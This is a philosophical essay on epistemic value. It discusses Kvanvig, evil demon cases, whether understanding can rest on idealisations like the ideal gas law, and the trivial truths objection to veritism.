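Kvanvig accepts that a true belief formed through intellectual virtue is better than a mere true belief, but he denies that this makes *knowledge* especially valuable. He assumes that any account of knowledge will need an extra condition to exclude Gettier cases. The conditions philosophers have proposed are complicated and look made up to fit the examples, and he sees nothing valuable in satisfying one of them. If he is right, knowledge is no better than a virtuously formed true belief that is not knowledge.

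A condition's complexity is only weak evidence that it has no value. The rules that make a trial fair are also long and full of exceptions, many of which lawyers added in response to particular cases, but fairness still matters. Michael DePaul has questioned the assumption that something with an ugly definition can't be especially valuable.

Sosa, Greco and Zagzebski can answer more directly that they don't need an extra condition. Smith's belief about the coins is true and competently formed, but it is not true *because* he formed it competently. Like the archer with the two gusts of wind, he lacks success that comes from competence, and we can see the value of such success without having Gettier cases in mind.

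This answer works for Smith, but it doesn't work for Henry if he lacks knowledge. His success seems to be due to his eyesight as much as it would be in a county with no façades, so we would need a further condition to exclude his kind of luck. Meeting that condition would make him less likely to make a mistake about the next barn, but it is hard to see how it would make his belief about this one any better. Kvanvig's challenge therefore succeeds if and only if Henry doesn't know. But his belief is equally good whether or not we call it knowledge, which suggests that success through ability is what is worth having for its own sake, even if it doesn't always amount to knowledge.

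## Is a justified belief worth having even when it is false?

Imagine a woman whose experiences are just like an ordinary person's, except that a powerful demon produces them all. She seems to see a fox in her garden for a full minute in good light, and believes that a fox is there. Neither the fox nor the garden exists, and her other beliefs about her surroundings are also false, though she weighs her evidence as well as anyone could.

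Descartes used such a demon to ask how anyone can know about the external world. In the early 1980s Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer used it to object to reliabilism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains. The victim's beliefs seem as justified as an ordinary person's, but they come from wholly unreliable processes, so justification does not seem to require reliability. Madison (2017), in *Epistemic Value and the New Evil Demon*, uses the case to argue that justification is good for its own sake. Madison holds that the victim's belief in the fox is epistemically good in some way. The belief is false, so its value can't come from being true. Its value can't come from leading to truth either, since careful observation never leads her to the truth about her surroundings, or from leading to knowledge, since only truths can be known.

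Madison's further conclusion, that truth is not the only *fundamental* epistemic good, doesn't follow. The earlier steps of the argument are all consistent with Sylvan's veritism, on which justification gets its value from truth without being a means to truth.

### Is the victim's belief really good?

Madison gives three reasons for thinking that the victim's belief is at least justified. First, it is reasonable, because she bases it on her experience just as other people do. Second, she ought to believe it, since it would be absurd for her to deny that there is a fox, or to suspend judgement, when she seems to see one and has no reason for doubt. Third, she is blameless, and Madison thinks that what makes her blameless also helps to justify her belief. By contrast, a lecturer who ignores a memo about an extra exam because supervising it would be inconvenient is to blame for still believing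 that he has only two exams, and his belief is unjustified for the same reason.

The second reason depends on the principle that people should believe what seems true to them unless they have grounds for doubt. Perrine (2020), in *On Some Arguments for Epistemic Value Pluralism*, rejects this principle, using an example from Peter Markie. A man looking at a walnut tree might also have the impression that someone planted it on 24 April 1914. He shouldn't believe this just because it seems true, since wishful thinking or bias can make almost anything seem true. The victim's belief therefore needs more support than the fox seeming real to her.

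Other philosophers say that she has only an excuse. An excuse clears someone of blame without making what she did good, so on this view her belief might have no value. *On Justifications and Excuses* argues that this reply fails, but Madison can partly avoid the dispute by using Cohen's example of two victims. One is careful, while the other jumps to conclusions and believes in the fox because she would like there to be one. Their beliefs are equally false and equally unreliable, yet the careful victim seems to be doing better as a thinker. Her belief might be only less bad, rather than good, but the veritist still has to explain the difference.

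### Methods that work elsewhere

Greco also appeals to demon victims. Pritchard replies that a method can have instrumental value even if it is unreliable in the conditions in which someone uses it. He points to Alvin Goldman's 1986 proposal that a justified belief comes from a process that is reliable in normal worlds. These are possible worlds in which our general beliefs about the actual world are true, including the belief that eyesight is a good guide to one's surroundings. Looking carefully is reliable in such worlds and wishful thinking is not, so on this proposal only the careful victim's beliefs are justified.

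As a theory of justification, the normal-worlds view has known problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that, on this view, clairvoyance could never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked perfectly, because it doesn't work in normal worlds. The view also makes it trivial that our most general beliefs are justified, since those beliefs define which worlds are normal. Goldman later tried instead to distinguish a strong kind of justification, which requires reliability, from a weak kind, which the victim has because she is blameless. BonJour objected that she seems just as justified as we are, and in the same sense.

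Madison raises a different objection, to a similar proposal by Sosa. Even if reliability elsewhere explains why we call the victim's belief justified, it doesn't explain why the belief is valuable where she is. An Australian $20 note is worthless in Bolivia if nobody there will exchange it, and penicillin would lose its instrumental value if all bacteria became resistant to it. The note and the medicine might still be worth keeping in case things change. Madison calls this potential value, and the victim's belief lacks even that because the demon will never let it be true.

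The objection seems decisive against treating the victim's belief as a means to truth. It also fits what Sylvan calls the Dud Principle, that vile coffee is no better for coming from a machine that usually makes good coffee. Sylvan points out that anyone who treats knowledge as the only fundamental good, and everything else as a means to it, faces the same difficulty, since the victim's belief doesn't lead to knowledge either.

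Pritchard has another reply that does not depend on reliability. People care about justification because they care about truth, and the victim is, from her own perspective, doing her best to believe what is true. This is plausible, but it locates the value in her attempt, and an attempt that cannot succeed is not a means to true belief. The reply therefore fits badly with Pritchard's purely instrumental veritism. It is close to Greco's suggestion that victims' beliefs have value because of the intentions or motives behind them, although Greco counts this value as a further fundamental good.

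### Kvanvig's list

If Kvanvig is right, the victim could have several other epistemic goods. His list includes making sense of things and having empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if it fits everything people can observe, whether or not it is true of what they can't. The victim's physics might fit and make sense of every experience the demon gives her, even though none of the objects it describes exist. She can also inquire responsibly, which would be a natural addition to the list.

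Perrine thinks it is unclear how Kvanvig's list of cognitive successes is supposed to refute veritism. Even if every success on the list has final value, truth might explain the value of them all. To rule this out, Kvanvig would have to show that at least one of them has a value that truth can't explain. An argument with that premise would no longer need the notion of cognitive success or the rest of the list.

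Veritists can explain fairly well why empirical adequacy is valuable. If the victim's theory predicts her experiences, it gives her true beliefs about what she will seem to see next. It is harder to explain the value of making sense of things in this way, because a story can make sense of her experiences without predicting any of them. But it is also less clear that such a story is an epistemic good and not just a comfort.

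Kvanvig himself offers a way to connect the victim's justification with truth. Suppose someone will win a million dollars if she sinks a basketball shot from half court, and nothing she can do will make success more likely. She can still throw the ball with the aim of scoring. Kvanvig calls this an intentional means, rather than an effective one, and extends the idea to beliefs people form by following their own standards for finding the truth. Perrine replies that a veritist can accept this, because it adds a new way for things to be valuable for the sake of truth, not another thing that is valuable for its own sake.

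This would give the careful victim's belief some value, but it might do the same for the careless victim's. Kvanvig counts a belief as subjectively justified even if the believer's standards are very poor. If the careless victim sincerely thinks hopeful hunches are a good guide to the truth, she is following her standards too. Greco's appeal to intentions has a similar problem, because both victims may intend to believe what is true.

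### A demon who tells no lies

Michael DePaul uses a different demon to argue that responding properly to experience is good in itself. This demon keeps a person's beliefs about her surroundings true but disconnects them from her experience. She correctly believes that she is sitting and reading a paper, but all she seems to see is an old Laurel and Hardy film. DePaul thinks something is epistemically wrong with her even though her beliefs are true. If so, the fault can't be that her way of responding to experience leads her to false beliefs. He concludes that believing in a way that fits one's experience has final epistemic value.

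Perrine objects that experience alone does not determine which beliefs are appropriate. When he was seven, the smell of coffee would not have entitled him to believe that someone was brewing it, but now it does. An expert birdwatcher may believe that a bird is a woodpecker when a beginner with the same visual experience should not. Which beliefs are appropriate therefore depends partly on a person's abilities, and DePaul's demon has changed its victim's abilities so drastically that we should not be confident about how the victim ought to respond. Perrine adds that the adult and the expert may trust their experience because they are reliable at recognising coffee and woodpeckers. If so, responding properly to experience would be good as a means to truth.

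The first objection weakens DePaul's argument, but the second faces the same difficulty as reliabilism. Suppose a deceived victim has spent what seems to her like ten years learning to recognise birds. She has never seen a real woodpecker or been right about one, yet her response to a new visual experience seems as appropriate as the real expert's. Perrine could say that the victim responds as a reliable person would, but that is again an appeal to methods that work elsewhere.

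### Valuing what is valuable

Perrine nevertheless accepts pluralism because of a general claim about value. Suppose a woman is pleased that her son is happy. Someone who knew of her pleasure but disliked it or was indifferent to it would seem insensitive. Perrine's explanation is that when someone has an appropriate attitude towards something good, it is appropriate to value her having that attitude. He also holds that a thing has final value if and only if it is appropriate to value it. It follows that valuing something of final value itself has final value, which is close to Hurka's principle. If true beliefs have final epistemic value, then so does being glad that someone has one.

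Perrine recognises that this shows only that there are several final goods, whereas pluralism requires several *fundamental* ones. He therefore imagines two people thinking about the same true belief, one of whom values it while the other is indifferent. Only the first attitude has final value, but both have the same object. The value of the object can't explain this difference, so Perrine concludes that the value of the first attitude is fundamental.

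This last step doesn't work. If two keys lie beside a safe and only one opens it, the safe's contents alone can't explain why that key is more valuable. But the key still gets its value from the contents, together with the fact that it fits the lock. In the same way, the first attitude could get its value from the true belief, together with the fact that the attitude is a fitting response to that belief. Perrine's own account of monism seems to allow this, since it requires only that an explanation of a thing's final value refer to its *connection* with one kind of good. His argument makes a good case for more than one final epistemic good, but truth may still be the only fundamental one.

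Sylvan's account also does little to explain why the careful victim's false belief is better than the careless victim's. Sylvan claims that a response to something good can have final value without involving a favourable attitude. Perrine doubts this, and if such an attitude is needed, the careless victim might be just as fond of the truth as the careful one.

### One careful, one careless

A veritist who counts only truth and the means to it has to say that the careful victim's belief in the fox is no better than the careless victim's. The problem can get worse when we consider degrees of confidence. Suppose the careful victim had a clear view and is 95 percent confident that there is a fox, while a third victim with the same view is only 50 percent confident because her horoscope warned her about animals. There is no fox, so their Brier penalties are about 0.90 and 0.25, and the horoscope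 reader is more accurate because she ignored good evidence.

Pettigrew's solution to the swamping problem, in *Veritism, Epistemic Risk, and the Swamping Problem*, lets a veritist rank one false belief above another only if the first had a better chance of being true. The demon leaves both victims' beliefs with no chance of being true, so Pettigrew's formula gives them the same value.

The veritist can still explain why people think the careful victim's belief is better. Dutant's explanation of why knowledge seems better than true belief applies here too. The careful victim believes as she ought to, like someone who chose the larger pile of lottery tickets and lost. Her habits would also serve her well almost anywhere else, and she may deserve credit for them as a person. Madison says that anyone who dismisses the judgement that her belief is good must give an independent reason, and Dutant's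 explanation is a reasonable attempt at one. But the veritist still has to accept that, when both are false, a belief based on good evidence is in itself no better than one based on a wish.

A pluralist can say that the careful victim's belief lacks truth but has another epistemic good. The belief of an ordinary person who really sees a fox has both goods, and the careless victim's belief has neither. This is the most natural ranking of the three, though Madison leaves open whether the good shared by the careful victim's and the ordinary person's beliefs is rationality, responsibility or responsiveness to evidence.

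Sylvan can give the same ranking without a second fundamental good. Someone who tries to help someone else out of concern, and fails through bad luck, does better than someone whose publicity stunt fails. Similarly, the careful victim shows respect for accuracy by believing only what is likely given how things seem to her. Sincerely wanting to be right is not enough to show that respect, so Sylvan can explain why the careless victim's belief is worse even if she wants the truth just as much.

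## Is understanding a further good, and can it rest on falsehoods?

The demon's careful victim responds well to her evidence but has hardly any true beliefs about her surroundings. Suppose a student has the opposite problem. She has memorised every sentence of a physics textbook, all of them true, and believes them because she trusts the author. One of them is the gas law PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. If someone asks her what will happen to a sealed steel can in a fire, she has no idea, because the book never mentions cans. A second student has forgotten most of the book but sees that the can keeps its volume and its gas, so the pressure must rise with the temperature. She can add that doubling the absolute temperature would double the pressure, and that with a sliding lid the gas would expand instead.

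The second student understands gases and the first does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Nozick's remark that understanding locates a thing "in a network of possibility", which fits the second student because she can say what would happen if things were different. A veritist can reply that she therefore has true beliefs about the can that the first student lacks. But we could add those to the book too, along with the answers to any other questions a physicist might ask about gases. The first student could memorise the longer book and answer every question correctly without seeing why any of her answers was right, rather like an AI system that predicts well without explaining.

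### Knowing a subject and understanding it

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that epistemologists should pay less attention to knowledge and more to understanding, which he thinks is more valuable. He distinguishes propositional from objectual understanding. Propositional understanding is understanding that something is the case. *Understanding in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of John understanding that he needs to meet Harold at 2 pm. Objectual understanding is understanding a subject, such as the behaviour of gases. Kvanvig thinks both kinds require a person to grasp how her beliefs fit together. He also thinks both require truth, though someone can understand a subject while having a few false beliefs about it.

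According to Kvanvig, understanding differs from knowledge in two ways. First, it comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says the Earth goes round the Sun because the Sun's gravity holds it. In a classroom she counts as understanding why, but the same answer would not be enough in a university seminar.

Second, Kvanvig thinks understanding can survive the kind of luck that destroys knowledge. In a case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone finds her house burnt down, and the fire chief tells her that faulty wiring was the cause. Unknown to her, the street is full of impostors in uniform, and she happened to ask the only real fire chief. Many philosophers would say she doesn't know the cause, just as they say Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Yet she has the right explanation, and it fits with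 what she knows about how fires start, so perhaps she understands why her house burnt down. Pritchard accepts this but thinks she would not understand if she had asked an impostor who guessed correctly, while Kvanvig thinks she could still understand even then. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, argues against Kvanvig that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can destroy it too.

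This dispute matters less to the value of understanding than it seems to. If understanding is especially good, that is presumably because of the connections a person sees, and she sees the same connections whether or not it was luck that she asked someone reliable.

In *I know. Therefore, I understand*, Berit Brogaard replies that Kvanvig's argument about those connections compares the wrong things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We speak of knowing a subject as well as of knowing that something is so. Understanding that the meeting is at 2 pm requires no more coherence among one's beliefs than knowing it does. Understanding chemistry requires a great deal of coherence, but so does knowing chemistry. Understanding therefore has no advantage over knowledge of the same kind. Kvanvig's point about degrees doesn't help him either, since one person can know chemistry better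 than another.

Brogaard's reply seems right, and it undermines Kvanvig's ranking of understanding above knowledge. But it doesn't help the veritist much. The student who memorised the textbook knows thousands of facts about physics, but she doesn't know physics in Brogaard's sense. The veritist still has to explain why what she lacks is good, whether we call it understanding or knowledge of a subject.

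Zagzebski once suggested that understanding is valuable because people can always tell whether they have it. Grimm objects that people often think they understand things they have badly misunderstood. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, discuss Pritchard's earlier view that understanding why something is so is always a substantial achievement, and therefore has the special value people mistakenly attribute to knowledge. The stranger in Chicago can tell a visitor the way in a few seconds, but she would have to do a lot of work herself to understand the city as he does. The difference is real, but Pritchard now denies that the value of achievements is specifically epistemic, so he can no longer use it to show that understanding is a further *epistemic* good.

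### What is false in the ideal gas law?

Kvanvig counts understanding as a good in addition to truth. Catherine Elgin poses a stronger challenge by denying that understanding has to consist mainly of truths. In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) argues that science uses models and idealisations (deliberate simplifications, such as treating a surface as frictionless) that are strictly false. Her best-known example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. No real gas obeys it exactly, but physicists use it to understand how real gases behave. She concludes that if these falsehoods are part of the understanding that science provides, truth cannot be the standard for judging that understanding.

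To see where the falsehoods are, it helps to derive the law. Picture a molecule of mass m bouncing back and forth between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. If it moves at speed v, each bounce changes its momentum by 2mv, and it returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v. Its average force on the wall is therefore mv²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives a pressure of mv²/V. For N molecules we add up these pressures, and since the average value of mv² in any one direction is kT, where k is a constant, the total is

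PV = NkT.

This is the ideal gas law, with the gas measured in molecules instead of moles.

The calculation lets each molecule travel the full length of the box, as if molecules had no size, and cross it at a constant speed, as if they did not attract one another. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, separates what is true in such a derivation from what is false. With a few changes, the main statements are:

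| Statement | True or false? |
|---|---|
| PV equals nRT exactly. | False of every real gas |
| PV is close to nRT at low pressures and high temperatures. | True |
| The pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls. | True |
| Molecules lose no energy in collisions. | Strictly false, but nearly true |
| Molecules have no size and do not attract one another. | False, and not even nearly true |
| At low pressures, their size and attraction make almost no difference to the pressure. | True |

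More accurate equations exist. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

has one constant, a, for the attraction between molecules and another, b, for the space they take up. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation 0.981. In a half-litre container, they give about 49 and 39.

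Elgin knows about these equations but denies that replacing the simple law with a more accurate one always improves understanding. If someone gives us an equation with extra terms where the simple one would do, she argues, we will assume that the extra terms matter. Nawar answers that the speaker can tell us they don't. He adds that this is a problem about *communicating* understanding, and that a person can grasp the longer equation without being misled by it.

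Elgin's example is also less straightforward than it looks. The law describes only the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. As Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding*, it contains nothing about molecules, and the false assumptions about them belong to its derivation. Some of Elgin's critics have defended the law and thought that was enough, but the harder case is the false assumption that molecules do not affect one another, which seems to help us understand why the law holds.

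### Using a falsehood without believing it

The ideal gas law itself is fairly easy to defend. A veritist can say that physicists believe PV is *approximately* nRT under ordinary conditions, which is true. Nawar also notes that chemists often describe it as a limiting law, which gases obey more closely as their pressure approaches zero. Neither defence works for the claim that molecules have no size, because that is not approximately true under any conditions.

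A better reply is that this falsehood conveys a truth about what makes a difference. For one mole of gas, physicists can describe the effects of the forces between molecules as accurately as they like with the virial equation,

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …,

where B reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, C interactions between groups of three, and so on. If the gas spreads out into a very large volume, all the terms after the 1 become tiny and only the ideal gas law is left. The forces exist, but in a thin gas they hardly affect the pressure. Michael Strevens and others think that pretending there are no such forces is a way of showing that they are irrelevant.

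We could perhaps reach this truth without the pretence by deriving the law from the virial equation, but Doyle and colleagues give two reasons against doing so. That derivation needs its own idealisation, since it lets the volume and the number of molecules grow to infinity. It also isn't clearly better for understanding. It tells us more about *why* the forces don't matter, but the simpler derivation makes it more obvious *that* they don't, and the calculation is easier. Doyle and colleagues conclude that the falsehood is more than a temporary substitute for something more accurate.

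They give an even more striking example. If physicists treat liquid helium as a gas whose atoms do not affect one another, they can predict that it will change into a new state at about 3.3 kelvin. It actually becomes a superfluid at 2.17 kelvin. The assumption is far from true of a liquid, and the predicted temperature is about 50 percent too high, but the model correctly predicts a transition.

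Doyle and colleagues agree with Elgin that understanding can rest on falsehoods, but they do not think this refutes veritism. In their view, the false assumption is valuable as a means, because it helps people to grasp true things, such as which features of a gas are irrelevant to its pressure. The helium model also fits this description, since it gets the temperature wrong but is valued mainly for a true prediction.

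Veritists can also reply, more simply, that using a falsehood does not require believing it. Pritchard, in *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, points out that scientists know the ideal gas law is an idealisation. They believe, correctly, that it is a useful tool for understanding real gases. Philosophers call this acceptance without belief, which means treating a claim as a premise for some purpose without thinking it true. Elgin draws the same distinction and recommends accepting these falsehoods, not believing them. Nawar sees no reason why veritists cannot do the same, since they object to *believing* falsehoods.

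Elgin can answer that the falsehoods are part of the understanding and not just tools for reaching it. But Nawar has a good argument against this. Someone who uses PV = nRT without realising that it isn't strictly true will understand gases better once she finds out, and what she gains is a true belief about the law. If recognising the falsehood improves her understanding, it would be odd for the falsehood to be part of that understanding on the same footing as the truths.

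The appeal to acceptance does not work for older theories, because people believed those. Copernicus believed the planets move in circles, and he surely had some understanding of their motions. But here understanding seems to increase with accuracy. Doyle and colleagues note that his theory was more accurate than Ptolemy's but less accurate than Kepler's, and gave less understanding than Kepler's. Elgin herself requires understanding to be grounded in fact, since otherwise a neat conspiracy theory would count as understanding. Her examples are a good reason not to require every statement in a theory to be true, but a veritist need not require that.

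### Does everything good about understanding come from truth?

Khalifa, one of Doyle's co-authors, defends veritism more systematically in *Understanding, Truth, and Epistemic Goals*. He first changes the goal from truth as such to *true answers to relevant questions*. A question is relevant if, for example, scientists are curious about it, have a professional duty to answer it, or need the answer to settle another relevant question. He then argues that each feature of understanding that critics of veritism have emphasised is either a true answer to a relevant question or a means to one, and that anything left over has no epistemic value.

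This works well for many of the features:

- **Simplified models.** Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation leaves out many of its actual causes. But Schelling was asking how segregation *could* result from individual choices, and the model gives a true answer to that.
- **Idealisations.** The claim that molecules do not interact is a false answer to a question nobody is asking when they derive the gas law. It helps them answer the question they are asking, which is why the law holds.
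- **Explanations and reasons.** An explanation answers a question beginning with "why", and giving reasons for an answer means answering follow-up questions about it.
- **Unity.** A theory that connects tides, planetary orbits and falling apples tells us what they have in common. If the theory is false, it may still lead to true predictions.

Two features are harder to account for in this way. One is salience, since people who understand a subject notice the important things. Khalifa replies that falsehoods can be salient too, and that making them salient usually leaves people worse off, so the value must lie in what people notice. The other is skill, which is valuable as a means to true answers insofar as it is an ability to find them. Khalifa says that critics who think skill has further epistemic value need to argue for it, and suggests that the rest of its value may be non-epistemic.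 For example, skills give people a sense of accomplishment and help them get jobs.

Khalifa argues only that veritism is one reasonable way to account for the value of understanding, not that veritism is true, and he succeeds for most of the features on his list. But the example of the student with the longer textbook provides the argument about skill that he asks for. She has memorised the true answer to every relevant question about gases, including the "why" questions and the follow-up questions. If the second student's skill is epistemically good only as a means to such answers, the first student would gain nothing by acquiring it, which is the swamping problem with skill in place of justification.

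Khalifa could say that no real book is complete, so the skill will always bring further truths. Goldman and Olsson said something similar about reliable methods. Both replies face the same difficulty, because the first student seems to be missing something even if nobody ever asks her another question. She also seems to be missing more than a sense of accomplishment, since she might be very proud of her memory.

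Adding truths to the book about how its facts depend on one another need not give her understanding, because she could memorise those too. She could learn the sentence "If the temperature of a sealed can doubles, so does the pressure, because the volume stays the same" without seeing how the last clause explains the rest. However many such sentences we add, she can treat each one as another item to remember. For a similar reason, Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm say that the fire investigator's grasp of causes is a kind of accuracy distinct from true belief.

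A veritist might object that someone who cannot see how the parts of a sentence are connected doesn't really believe it. Believing that the pressure rises *because* the volume is fixed may require some ability to apply the idea to other cases. That is plausible for extreme rote learning. But people commonly believe explanations they barely grasp, as when a patient accepts a doctor's account of why a drug works. The patient believes the explanation well enough to act on it and repeat it, but understands it less well than the doctor does.

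### Wanting the truth and wanting to understand it

Pritchard's *Understanding and veritism* begins with a case like the patient's. An expert tells an inquirer the correct answer to her question, so she knows it is correct, but it makes no sense to her. It seems she should keep inquiring until she understands it. If so, the goal of inquiry is understanding, not merely truth or the ordinary knowledge she already has. Pritchard thinks the popularity of this idea is one reason veritism has lost support.

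Pritchard accepts that inquiry aims at understanding but denies that this counts against veritism. He says that someone who cares about the truth will want to understand it. In his view, she wants "cognitive contact with reality", and a single important truth may give her more of it than many minor ones. *Veritic Desire* (Pritchard 2021) describes the desire to understand the fundamental nature of reality as a more refined form of a crude drive for truth, not as a separate desire for something else.

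This describes many inquirers well. A person who said that she loved the truth about gases but had no wish to understand them would be hard to take seriously. But even if everyone who wants truth also wants understanding, that doesn't tell us which is fundamental. Pluralists can agree that lovers of truth seek understanding and explain it by saying that both are good. Pritchard relies on the idea of an intellectually virtuous inquirer to decide what a love of truth involves. *Intellectually Virtuous Inquirer and the Practical Value of Truth* objects that this is circular, since the inquirer is virtuous partly because she prefers weighty truths, and those truths are better because she seeks them. The argument about understanding may be circular in a similar way. If seeking understanding is part of what makes an inquirer virtuous, we can't use her preferences to show that its value comes from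 truth.

Contact with reality raises the same difficulty. If it only means having true beliefs, even important ones, the first student could have as much of it as the second. If it also requires seeing how things depend on one another, it already includes understanding, and a pluralist can fairly ask why it should count as truth alone.

A veritist could answer this by giving up the claim that everything except truth is good only as a means. On an account like Sylvan's, understanding could be a fitting way of valuing truths, much as appreciation is a fitting way of valuing beauty. The second student would then be better off because she responds more fittingly to the truths about gases, and the value of her response would still come from those truths. This also explains why a coherent but completely mistaken theory of the planets is not equally good to have. But this account makes understanding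 a final epistemic good, and it must explain why seeing connections is a more fitting response to a truth than believing it on excellent authority. Sylvan's four ways of valuing accuracy, from coherence to knowledge, do not obviously explain this, since the first student could have all four.

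## Must a lover of truth value trivial truths?

The student who memorised the physics textbook could have gained as many true beliefs by memorising a telephone directory. If true belief is the only fundamental epistemic good, it is hard to see why memorising the directory would have been worse.

Pritchard illustrates the problem with two doors, each hiding a single true proposition. One is a deep truth about the nature of the universe, and the other is about the twelfth item on a café menu. Nearly everyone would rather open the first door. But someone who wanted only truth would get one truth from either, so it seems she shouldn't care which she opens. Pritchard calls this the trivial truths objection and thinks it has probably been the most pervasive objection to veritism.

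A related objection concerns whole inquiries. Suppose a physicist has a 10 percent chance of discovering a new law this year, while someone who spends the year measuring grains of sand is certain to learn 10,000 truths. The physicist will learn other things along the way, but probably fewer than 10,000. If the aim is to have as many true beliefs as possible, she should give up physics and measure sand.

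Michael DePaul put the objection in terms of sets of beliefs. Take a well-established scientific theory together with all the evidence for it. Then take an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and about whatever is passing through one's mind. DePaul expects most people to say that the first set is epistemically better. Hu (2016), in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, reduces this to two premises:

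1. If veritism is true, any two sets with the same number of true beliefs have the same epistemic value.
2. Some sets with the same number of true beliefs differ in epistemic value.

A veritist has to reject one of them. So does anyone who thinks knowledge, rather than truth, is the only final epistemic good, since people can know simple sums and menu items as well as they know physics.

### Accepting that all truths are equal

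Some philosophers reject the second premise. Hu writes that Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch think it is worth believing, from a purely epistemic point of view, that the number of grains of sand on a certain beach is even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to make this less odd. Helping the poor is good even when one ought to be saving a drowning child instead. In the same way, every true belief might have some value, though other things are often more important.

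This explains why nobody should spend a year measuring sand, but it doesn't explain the preference between the doors. Opening either door takes the same effort, so no competing good outweighs the truth about the menu. Someone who thinks the two truths are epistemically equal must say we prefer the deep one for a non-epistemic reason, such as its usefulness. But Pritchard points out that a deep truth about our place in the universe might have no practical use, while a trivial one might be useful. A hungry person could have good reason to open the second door, even though the truth behind the first is better.

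### Weighting truths by interest

The other option is to let some truths count for more than others. Pritchard thinks Alvin Goldman can't do this, because he reads Goldman as wanting people to have as many true beliefs as possible, on any subject. That seems unfair to Goldman, who counts only questions that interest the inquirer in *Knowledge in a Social World*. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm take the same book to imply that a true belief has no epistemic value if it answers a question that neither the inquirer nor her society wants answered.

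We can write this as a weighted sum. If *a* is a person's accuracy on a question and *w* is the question's weight, her total is

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

Suppose we have four yes-or-no questions, one about whether the universe's expansion is accelerating and three about a café menu. An astronomer has a credence of 0.9 in the true answer to the first and 0.5 in the true answers to the others. A regular customer at the café has 0.5 on the first and 0.9 on the others. If accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty, a credence of 0.9 in the truth scores 0.99 and one of 0.5 scores 0.75.

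| | Universe | Menu (three questions) | Total with equal weights | Total if the universe question has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer | 0.99 | 2.25 | 3.24 | 12.15 |
| Regular customer | 0.75 | 2.97 | 3.72 | 10.47 |

The customer is ahead if all the questions have equal weight. The astronomer is ahead if the first question counts for more than three times as much as each question about the menu, as it does with the larger weight.

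However, if trivial truths have any fixed positive weight, a large enough number of them will outweigh any deep truth. Hu imagines someone who knows how many commas are on each page of every book published since 1990. Hu puts the number of books at more than 2.2 million, which at 200 pages each makes more than 440 million truths. Hu thinks that all of these together are worth less than the single truth that oxygen is necessary for combustion, so the truth about oxygen would need more than 440 million times the weight of a truth about commas.

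A veritist could avoid such numbers by giving the comma truths no weight, but then a true belief about commas would be no better than a false one. That seems too strong, because miscounting the commas is still a mistake, even if an unimportant one. The veritist could instead let each further truth of the same kind count for less, but then she needs a reason to choose one rate of decline over another.

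### Does a deep truth contain more truth?

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, offers a way to prefer the deep truth without any weights. Suppose the doors hide these two propositions:

- Affan has a daughter.
- Affan has a daughter and a son.

An inquirer would prefer the second, but only because it gives her more truth. Treanor thinks she might prefer a deep truth to a trivial one for the same reason. The word "and" makes the extra truth obvious in Affan's case, but it's often unclear how much truth a sentence contains. Bertrand Russell said that "Socrates is dead" is two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. A sentence giving the distance between two grains of sand might contain one truth, or three, or five, depending on whether we count the claims that each is a grain of sand and that each exists. Counting sentences to measure truth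 is therefore like counting swigs to measure whisky. If we can't tell how much truth is behind each door, the preference for one door doesn't show that people want anything besides truth.

Treanor goes further in *Truth and Epistemic Value*, arguing that having more truth doesn't mean having a greater number of truths. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* clearly contains more truth than a tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland. A book of every truth the pamphlet leaves out would therefore contain more truth than a book of every truth the encyclopaedia leaves out. Yet each of these two books would contain infinitely many truths, and presumably the same infinite number, so the difference can't be a difference in number. Treanor does not say what the difference is.

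Hu objects that veritists value true *beliefs*, not true sentences. A person can believe that two grains of sand are a certain distance apart without believing everything that follows from that, and how many truths she believes is a psychological question. Hu also doubts that we could measure how much truth a proposition contains. If a proposition contained everything it entails, every proposition would contain infinitely many truths, and even false propositions entail some truths.

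The commas are a more serious problem for Treanor. He introduces the encyclopaedia by asking who learns more, a person who learns its contents or one who learns the pamphlet's. If we ask the same question about the commas and the oxygen, the natural answer is that the person who learned 440 million comma counts learned more. She seems to have learned more truth but less that was worth learning. Treanor is right that DePaul hasn't shown his two sets to contain equal amounts of truth, but it is hard to believe that deep truths are always better because there is more truth in them.

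### Is significance a second value?

Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm reject DePaul's first premise. Veritists say that *only* true beliefs have fundamental epistemic value, which does not mean that all true beliefs have it, or have it equally. Hu compares this to the claim that only human beings can do philosophy, which doesn't imply that everyone is equally good at it. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm say that a true belief is more valuable the more we want an answer to the question it answers. We want to know whether the expansion of the universe is accelerating, but not whether an even number of people have visited the David Hume memorial. A large bet on the number of visitors would make that question significant too, though only for a practical reason.

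Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm deny that this makes significance a second epistemic value. They say significance only measures how much value a true belief has. Hu thinks this view is inconsistent with their claim that truth is the only property with fundamental value. The belief about the universe and the belief about the memorial are equally true, so their truth can't fully explain why one is better.

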